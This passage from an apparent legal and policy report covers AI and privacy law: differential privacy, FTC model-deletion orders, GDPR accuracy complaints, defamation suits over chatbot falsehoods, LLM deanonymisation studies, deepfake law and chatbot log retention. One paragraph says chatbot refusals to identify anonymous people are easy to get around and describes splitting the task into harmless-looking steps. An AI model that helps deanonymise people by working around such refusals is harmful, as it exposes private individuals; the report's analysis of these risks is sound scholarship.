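A developer can avoid much of this trouble by limiting what the model learns from any one text in the first place. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives this a mathematical definition. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one item changed, such as one person's post removed. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

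Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one item can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where that limit fails. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose a model trained without a woman's post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing her illness when someone asks about her. If ε is 2, training on her post can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, or about 7.4, raising it to about 7.4 in 10,000. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the upper limit on the probability is above 1 and gives her no guarantee. Companies sometimes advertise differential privacy without stating ε, and the claim means little without it.

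In this method, the training software limits how far any one piece of text can move the weights, then adds random noise to each adjustment. The noise hides the contribution of individual texts, but it also hides some of what the model should learn, so developers need much more computing power to compensate.

Google published the largest test of the approach in September 2025. It trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, from scratch with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google's researchers found no detectable memorisation using the 50-token test. VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, such as GPT-2, and clearly worse than Google's own non-private model of the same size. Few companies would accept that loss in a commercial chatbot, though it might be acceptable for a narrow tool trained on medical records.

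Google's guarantee also covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people. If five separate sequences mention the same woman's illness, the effective ε for that fact rises to about 10, the value at which the protection in the example above disappeared. Differential privacy therefore works best against accidental memorisation of something that appears once. It must also be applied during the original training, so it cannot help someone whose data is already in a model.

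### Orders to destroy a model

Deleting the whole model is technically simple, and the FTC has required it several times. Its orders depend on how the company got the data, whether or not the weights contain any personal data. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" built with it, as Mintz (2024) reports. The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so losing the model may be the only serious penalty.

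The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The table lists four later cases.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement required the company to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had left | Those people's photos and videos, and models and algorithms developed with users' uploads |
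| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | They collected data from children as young as eight without parents' permission | The children's data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | It used face recognition in hundreds of pharmacies without reasonable safeguards | Images collected for the system, and algorithms or products built with them |
| OkCupid and Match Group, 2026 | OkCupid gave users' photos to an AI company despite its privacy promises | Nothing |

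The FTC alleged that Everalbum automatically turned on face recognition for users of its Ever app outside three American states and the European Union, and did not let them turn it off. The company used their photos to develop face recognition software that it sold to businesses under another name. If the FTC had ordered it to delete only the photos, Everalbum could have kept the valuable product it had made from them. Rohit Chopra, another commissioner at the time, called the order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, because the FTC had let earlier violators keep their algorithms.

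The other two orders extended the remedy. The WW settlement covered "affected work product", which included models and algorithms, and imposed a $1.5 million penalty, as the children's privacy statute allows (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). The FTC's main complaint against Rite Aid was that its use of facial recognition on customers was "reckless" and disproportionately affected people of colour. The order banned the chain from using the technology for five years (Axios, *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban*, 2023) and required it to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had built with them.

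Current commissioners appear less keen on ordering deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that on 30 March 2026 Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, described the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. The OkCupid settlement came out the same day. In 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million photos, with location and demographic data, to the face recognition company Clarifai without telling its users. The settlement prohibited OkCupid and its parent company from misrepresenting their data practices but required no payment or deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data also required no deletion.

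Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Trahan welcomed the deletion but thought the agency should never have accepted less. The models may have been in use for over a decade, but Clarifai did not say how long it had used them.

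The FTC still orders companies to delete the data itself. Its final order against an education-technology provider, first proposed in December 2025, requires deletion within 90 days, according to Alston & Bird. But deleting stored data costs a company much less than deleting a product.

None of the models in these cases was a general-purpose chatbot. Everalbum's software depended on its users' photos, so destroying both was reasonable. If a chatbot's developer had unlawfully used one forum among millions of websites, destroying the whole model would take a service away from hundreds of millions of users to correct a violation that affected a few thousand people. A regulator might instead order the developer to leave the forum out of its next model and to block related outputs until then.

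### One request to every data broker

California has made deletion much easier where companies keep ordinary records. Its general privacy law gives residents a right to delete only the information a business collected from them, which leaves out data brokers, companies that buy and sell information about people they have never dealt with. The Delete Act of 2023 closed this gap by requiring the state's privacy agency to build a single deletion system, which opened in January 2026.

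A resident proves that she lives in California and enters details such as her name, date of birth, email address and phone number. The request then goes to more than 500 registered brokers. Since August 2026, they have had to check the system at least every 45 days, delete matching records and keep deleting any new ones they obtain. The state can fine a broker $200 per request for each day of delay. Brokers must also report whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year.

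The system works because a broker's database has a row for each person. Software can compare an email address with the rows, delete the match, and confirm that it is gone. Model weights have no such rows, and one email address may have slightly affected billions of weights. The request also applies only to the broker. If a broker sold a woman's file to an AI developer in 2024, deleting the broker's copy in 2026 does not remove it from the developer's dataset or model.

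An AI developer could itself be a data broker if it sells personal data about strangers. Under AB 1008, a privacy agency might argue that a company sells such data when it licenses a model that can output it. That argument would face a large obstacle, because most of what a language model can repeat about people comes from the public web and is therefore exempt.

### The forum post after training

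Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis asks the developer to delete everything it has taken from her signed post on the open forum.

If she lives in Lyon, she can demand the deletion of the stored page if the developer had no legal ground for copying it or if her objection succeeds. Under Hamburg's reading, the developer would then only have to stop its chatbot from producing the information. Under the EDPB's reading, the French regulator would ask whether the model is anonymous. She could type her name into the chatbot to see whether it mentions her illness, but it would prove little if it didn't. The developer would have to show that extraction is very unlikely. If the developer could not, the regulator would probably accept a filter now and the removal of her post before the next training run. Retraining a large model for one post would be hard to justify because regulators have to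 consider cost and the amount of data involved.

Her request would probably fail in California because the post is public and so is not personal information, whether it is in a file or in an AI system. Even if the forum had been open only to members, the general right of deletion would not clearly apply, because the developer copied the post from a website and did not collect it from her. The broker system would help only if a broker held nonpublic information about her.

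Virginia's right of deletion is broader in that it covers data a company obtained about a person from someone else. She could use it to remove a members-only post from the developer's dataset, but the statute does not mention models. The right would not cover the post on the open forum, which the law exempts.

The FTC could not easily help her either, unless the forum's owner had promised to keep members' posts private and then sold them for training. That would closely resemble the OkCupid case, in which the FTC's settlement did not require anyone to delete or change the models.

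## What a model says about people

A person who cannot find out what a model's weights contain can still read its answers about her. A chatbot might state something false about her, or correctly guess something she never told anyone. An image generator might produce a fake nude picture of her. A landlord might rely on an answer in deciding whether to rent her a flat. Different laws apply in each case, and Congress has passed a new law only for the fake pictures.

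### False statements under the GDPR

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer gave his home town and number of sons correctly, but nobody had ever accused him of a crime.

In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator on Holmen's behalf. The complaint relied on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which obliges a company to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and train the model further so that it would describe Holmen accurately, and suggested a fine. OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong, and noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot comply.

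Noyb had brought a simpler complaint in April 2024. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI told him it could not correct the date. It offered to filter or block the information when a prompt contained his name, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Noyb has not reported a decision on either complaint. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Irish regulator moved Schrems's complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. Noyb still listed Holmen's as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it. Noyb had tried to keep Holmen's case out of Ireland by directing the complaint at OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office, where it could find only 22 employees on LinkedIn, made no real decisions about the model, but the Irish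 regulator took over as lead authority. The regulator's review of five years of AI supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), has separate sections on transparency, legal grounds and children, but none on accuracy.

The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. That would exclude a short story a user had asked for, but the answer Holmen received read like a biography. It also seems wrong to exclude a statement just because it is false, since a right of correction would then cover very little. The EU's data protection regulators advised in 2007 that information need not be true to be personal data.

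OpenAI's better argument is probably that a filter may be the only reasonable step if no known method can reliably correct one fact in a model. A warning alone is unlikely to be enough. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that users would probably take the chatbot's answers about people as accurate, and that telling them otherwise did not satisfy the accuracy principle.

### Why one fact is hard to correct

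A wrong date of birth is harder to correct in a model than in a customer file, where a clerk can change one field. A model has no such field, and the weights that produce the wrong date also help produce answers about other people and subjects.

The wrong date may also never have appeared in the training data. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, used birthdays to explain why models invent facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that rarely appears in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in that data appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training often fails to fix this, because most tests award points for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Deleting every page about Schrems from the training data would therefore make a wrong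 date more likely.

Researchers can edit a model directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, so a model with a corrected birth date might still give an age based on the old date. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that as they made many edits to the same model, one after another, its other abilities declined gradually and then collapsed. A company that received thousands of correction requests could not safely handle them this way.

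Web search partly solves the problem because the chatbot can base its answer on a current page. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT no longer gives the murder story when someone asks about Holmen, which noyb attributes to its internet access. But a correct answer with search does not show that anyone has corrected the model, which might still invent a story when used without search.

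### Defamation suits

American law imposes no general duty of accuracy on chatbots, so people have sued for defamation. A plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about her to someone else. A private person usually must also prove negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

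Mark Walters, a radio host, lost the first major case. According to the law firm Benesch, ChatGPT had told a user that Walters embezzled money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the judge found that a reasonable reader in that user's position would not have taken the claim as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

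Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his suit against Google. He lists 22 false statements that its AI products generated between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he had been convicted of assault. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. Starbuck had complained publicly in 2023 about earlier false answers and had written to Google's legal department twice, most recently two days before the first of the 22 statements. If the responsible employees received those letters and did nothing, a jury might find actual malice.

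The ruling does not establish that Google defamed Starbuck. At this stage a Delaware plaintiff only has to show that his claim is possible, and Google had assumed for its motion that an AI answer can be defamatory. Adams also accepted, for now, a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. This is poor evidence, because a chatbot can make up the number of users too. Google did not base its motion on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

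A business may find it easier to prove harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading about a supposed settlement, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The company wants more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

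In 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI Overviews and held that free speech does not protect statements that an algorithm generates, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Google said it would appeal.

The Walters and Starbuck rulings suggest that a company may escape liability for an error it did not know about, but that its position weakens once someone has reported the error. That gives Americans some of what the GDPR's right of correction gives Europeans, though Americans have to sue to enforce it.

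### Guesses about people

A chatbot can also reveal true facts about a person that no document states. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected comments by 520 Reddit users and had people label eight attributes of the users, such as age, income and location. They then asked language models to infer these attributes from the comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three was right 95 per cent of the time. In one example, the clue to a commuter's location was a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The labels were human readers' judgements, so the scores partly measure how well the model agreed with careful people.

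Later studies have used pictures and better models. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six systems on more than 500 invented profiles, each with 12 private attributes, and found them faster and more accurate than people at inferring those attributes. However, other AI models graded the answers, and invented profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones. In April 2025, ChatGPT users began uploading photos of bars and street corners, and the chatbot often named the place correctly, according to *Position* (2025). *Position* also found that only 5.8 per cent of the published research it reviewed concerned such indirect inference.

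Inferring personal details from someone's writing takes no special skill. One set of instructions in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells a model to infer a single attribute, such as income or home city, from a few texts. It tells the model to avoid stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the texts offer no support. People also have trouble protecting themselves. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that software that removes names and cities from a text is much less effective against clues such as a distinctive landmark.

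A model can also often identify who wrote a set of online posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames from the summary, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent. When it offered a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

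The researchers then compared a language model system with an older statistical method at matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They limited each method's guesses so that 99 per cent were correct. The older method found 0.1 per cent of the matches and the new one found 45.1 per cent. On a harder task, linking the same person's comments in different Reddit film communities, the new system found 2.8 per cent.

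The 67 per cent probably overstates the risk to a careful user, because people who link to their LinkedIn page have made little effort to hide. But the agent also named 9 of 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The researchers could not fully verify those matches.

These results could bring more data under privacy law. Whether a post under a nickname counts as personal data depends partly on how hard it is to find the author, and a model can now do for a few dollars what once took an investigator hours. Companies may no longer be able to argue that removing names makes their users' posts anonymous.

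In Europe, a correct guess about an identifiable person is almost certainly personal data. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that opinions and assessments about someone can be personal data, and in 2022 that information from which others can deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as sensitive. California's law lists inferences used to build a profile of a consumer as personal information. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that a company must disclose these inferences on request, even if it drew them from public information that it need not disclose. Most laws modelled on Virginia's do not mention inferences, but their definition of personal data includes information "linked" to a person, which seems broad enough to cover them.

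Rights to delete or correct personal data may not help someone much when a model guesses something about them. The guess often does not exist until someone asks for it, so there is nothing to delete beforehand, and a right of correction does not help if the guess is accurate. State privacy laws regulate businesses, so they do not apply to a jealous former partner who asks a model for such a guess. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities.

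A more useful rule might require AI companies to make their chatbots refuse requests to identify anonymous people. Some chatbots already refuse, but refusals are easy to get around. One researcher, whose work Lermen and colleagues extended, identified some of the interviewed scientists by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless. A strict rule would also stop a journalist from using a chatbot to find out who runs an anonymous propaganda account.

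### Fake intimate images

Congress did write a new rule for one kind of output. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate without a recorded vote in February 2025 and the House by 409 to 2 in April. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or computer-generated. Publishing such an image of an adult can bring up to two years in prison. This part took effect immediately.

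The second part applies to platforms, meaning websites and apps that host what their users post. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people report such images and must remove each one, along with any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The requester must identify the image, sign the request and state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The FTC can seek $53,088 for each violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

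The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. It then announced in May that it had warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they appeared to lack a removal process. In September the FTC was still asking the public for complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The law punishes publication and requires removal, but it does not prohibit making a fake image or selling the software that makes one.

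Prosecutors have moved faster. On 8 September 2026 a judge sentenced James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, to 15 years in prison. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that Strahler harassed several women and posted hundreds of abusive images, some of which he made with AI. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, so the Act accounts for only part of the sentence.

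Free speech groups objected mainly to the 48-hour rule. The Act protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith, but they risk a penalty if they keep it online. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest the removal and sets no specific penalty for a false request, so someone could use it against satire or news photographs. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The objection is much weaker against the criminal part, which requires knowing publication and, for images of adults, exempts matters of public concern.

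Courts may also find it easier to uphold a law that protects real people. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects the private possession of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse if they depict no real child. The Take It Down Act covers only images of identifiable people.

The Act passed largely because it avoided the questions on which privacy bills fail, so it gives little support to the prediction that privacy would bring the parties together, even though IAPP called it a "resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation". It left state laws on such images in place, gave victims no new right to sue platforms, and placed no limits on training data or advertising. Companies including Meta, Google and Snap endorsed it, and Melania Trump's support helped with Republicans.

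The DEFIANCE Act addressed the same harm but would have let victims sue the people who made or shared the fakes. The Senate passed it without objection in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Decisions about people

Some harm comes from how people use a model's answers. State privacy laws differ on the right to opt out of profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. Several states limit the right to "solely automated" decisions, so a company can avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve the result. Iowa and Utah give no such right. Minnesota also lets a person ask why a profiling system reached its result and what she could have done to get a different one.

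The SECURE Data Act would add a similar profiling opt-out to federal law. It would help people in states without a privacy law, but an opt-out protects only people who know they are being profiled. The bill's broad preemption clause could also override stronger state rules.

California has the most detailed rules, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, which applies when they use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a decision about someone's finances, housing, education, employment or health care. A business must tell people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system reached its result. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

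The rules do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Merely clicking "approve" would not be enough. The privacy agency's earlier drafts also covered behavioural advertising and systems that only helped a person decide. The agency narrowed them in 2025 after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom.

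European law prohibits companies from making solely automated decisions with significant effects on people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells AI assessments of tenants, even if a landlord makes the final choice.

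### The stranger and the politician

The woman with multiple sclerosis would have little protection in most of the United States if a stranger asked a chatbot about her. An answer that accurately repeats her public post is exempt from most state privacy laws, and it cannot be defamatory because it is true. If the chatbot falsely said she had been evicted, she could complain to the company and perhaps sue. But she would probably never learn of it because only the stranger would see the answer, whereas Holmen discovered the murder story by asking about himself.

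If the stranger is a landlord, her rights depend mostly on the size of his business and how he chooses tenants. In California, from January 2027, a company that rents out thousands of flats and lets software reject applicants would have to notify her and offer an opt-out or an appeal. The rules would not cover a manager who read the chatbot's guess about her income and then made his own decision. The federal Fair Housing Act may protect her better. It generally prohibits a landlord from rejecting a tenant because of a disability, whether he learned of it from a chatbot or a neighbour, though she would have to prove that the disability was his reason.

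In France, she could object to the AI company's use of her data and ask it to stop producing her diagnosis. The company would struggle to show a compelling reason to refuse, because a stranger's curiosity about a private person's illness is a weak justification.

Suppose a politician wants a chatbot to stop mentioning his drunk-driving conviction, which is real and appears in public court records. American privacy laws exempt it, and defamation law requires a false statement. A statute that forced the company to remove it would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state can rarely punish someone for publishing truthful information obtained lawfully. It is less settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech, and a federal judge in Florida declined to decide that at an early stage of a case in May 2025. Even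 if the answer is not speech, voters have their own interest in receiving the information.

European law would let him ask for deletion, but he would probably lose there too. The GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for freedom of expression and information. Since 2014, the EU's highest court has also told search engines to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the information, which depends partly on the person's role in public life. An old conviction matters more when the person is running for office, so a retired shop assistant with the same record would have a much better case.

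That balance is hard to build into a chatbot, because the easiest remedy, a filter on a name, blocks true and false statements alike. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had helped expose. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name. The filter stopped the false story, but it also prevented anyone from using ChatGPT to ask about his record as mayor.

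## Records of conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marriages, and the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps a copy. American privacy law covers that copy more clearly than it covers a public forum post, but the company largely decides how long to keep the copy and whether to train AI models on it. Courts and government agencies can sometimes obtain it.

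### What the companies keep

Chatbot records include more than the words of a conversation. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026, the company collects prompts, uploaded files, pictures and recordings, along with the user's IP address, device details and general location. Users who connect their address books also upload the details of friends who have never used ChatGPT. Memory features store facts such as a user's name or interests for later conversations, and safety software scores conversations that may break the company's rules.

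The table compares the rules for consumer accounts in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Company | Does it train on chats? | How long does it keep an ordinary chat? | What can outlast deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Chats it has already separated from the account; data it needs for security or legal reasons |
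| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | De-identified training copies, up to 5 years; chats flagged for breaking the rules, up to 2 years, and their safety scores, up to 7 |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

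OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a private mode that keeps a chat out of training, but the chat isn't deleted immediately. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if she clicks the thumbs-up button under an answer, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out also applies only to future training. Anthropic tells users that their chats will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

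Safety work gives companies a reason to keep more records. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, its most capable, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The change mainly affects business customers, since Anthropic already kept consumers' chats. A strict minimisation rule would have to allow for this, because companies need such records to investigate attacks.

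The companies differ most over advertising. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use conversations with its chatbot to choose ads and recommendations from 16 December 2025, and that people could avoid this only by not using the chatbot. According to 9to5Mac, Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation to show ads. OpenAI personalises ads for people on its Free and Go plans, who can change the settings. Google does not use Gemini chats for ads and promises to tell users if that changes.

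### Training by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford University, is the most detailed comparison of these policies. The researchers analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. They needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface.

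The study covers what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. The researchers also treated wording such as "may" as a sign that a company trains on chats, unless the company expressly denied doing so. That seems fair, since a company that did not train on chats would have good reason to say so.

Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. OpenAI now also says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. But a chat can still contain sensitive information after names are removed. King and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions being HIV-positive and says they contracted it through drug use, a detail that a medical form might never record.

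Anthropic had been the only one of the six that trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. In August 2025 it announced that existing users would have to decide by 8 October whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude, and that it would extend retention to five years for those who agreed. A screen that forces a choice is better evidence of agreement than a setting deep in a menu. However, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had set the switch to "on" by default, and the Stanford researchers classify the new system as opt-out.

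Business customers usually get the opposite default from consumers. OpenAI does not train on business data unless the customer opts in, so a law firm's questions have more protection than a patient's questions on the free plan.

### What existing law requires

The FTC could enforce a promise to delete chats within 30 days. Meta's policy lets the company keep information "as long as we need it", which gives the agency much less to enforce.

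Most comprehensive state laws also require opt-in consent for health data, and a training setting that is on by default does not appear to qualify. A company that trained on what the woman with multiple sclerosis typed about her symptoms would probably have to rely on the disputed exception for internal research.

California's right to limit the use of sensitive data applies only if a company uses the data to infer characteristics about people. OpenAI states in its policy that it does not process sensitive data for that purpose.

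The right to deletion works better for chats than for web pages. Even California's narrower version applies, because the company collected the chats directly from the user. But the right does not clearly cover de-identified copies, and a company may keep data that another law requires it to keep.

Wiretapping law has given people another way to sue. A 1967 California statute prohibits secretly listening to private conversations and lets victims claim $5,000 per violation. ChatGPT users have a weak claim against OpenAI because OpenAI is a party to the conversation. The claim is stronger when one company's customer service runs on another's AI. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to Verizon and other businesses alleged that Google's software had listened to their calls. A federal judge let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own products,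 whether or not it had done so.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, still protects a hospital's copy of a patient's records after she gives them to a consumer chatbot, but it generally doesn't protect the chatbot company's copy. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to their accounts. OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, and the FTC could enforce that promise. An FTC rule also requires health apps outside HIPAA to notify users of data breaches.

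### The New York Times and 20 million chats

A court can order a company to keep chats it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have erased, including conversations users had deleted.

The order covered most consumer accounts and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, but not its Enterprise or Edu customers. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the duty to keep chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company still held some data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access this data. The users whose chats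 OpenAI kept had no part in the lawsuit, and most of them probably never heard of the order.

Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats. The sample was randomly selected from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected that proposal and the company's privacy objection, upholding Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary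 in IP Suit* (2026)).

The judges had reason to want a broad sample, because chats that do not reproduce articles could help show whether reproduction is common or rare, which matters to OpenAI's own defence. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order limits who may see the logs. But Lermen and colleagues' work on online posts suggests that removing names may not stop a determined reader from identifying someone who described her life at length. These users' privacy therefore depends heavily on the protective order.

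### Whether a chat can be privileged

Conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged, so courts cannot force the client to disclose them. Judges disagreed in 2026 about whether similar protection covers legal questions people ask a chatbot.

Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude in 2025 to prepare his defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording those conversations when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, did not apply either, because in Rakoff's view it exists to shield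 lawyers' thinking. The result might have been different if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude.

Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The point about training seems overstated, because Rakoff cited the policy of February 2025, and the Stanford researchers say that Anthropic then trained only on the chats of consumers who had opted in. The point about disclosure is stronger. If other judges follow it, whether users' chats stay out of court could depend on the wording of a privacy policy that few users read.

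AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that a Michigan magistrate judge reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* on the same day that Rakoff announced his decision in court. The plaintiff was representing herself, so no lawyer could have directed her work, and the judge treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom she had disclosed her thinking. In June, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that a Texas court had also protected a party's consultation of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. The facts differ enough for all three rulings to stand, but the rulings leave people with legal problems unsure what they can safely type into a chatbot.

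Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for an "AI privilege" like the one that protects conversations with doctors and lawyers. The main argument against it, quoted by Rakoff, is that privileges protect a relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A broad privilege would also help AI companies resist demands for their logs, including in lawsuits over their own conduct.

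### Requests from the police

American police generally need a warrant to read someone's email, and OpenAI applies the same standard to chats. Under its policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, OpenAI discloses the content of chats to American authorities only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. A subpoena, which does not require a judge to find probable cause, is enough for information such as account details. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, it may disclose data without a warrant.

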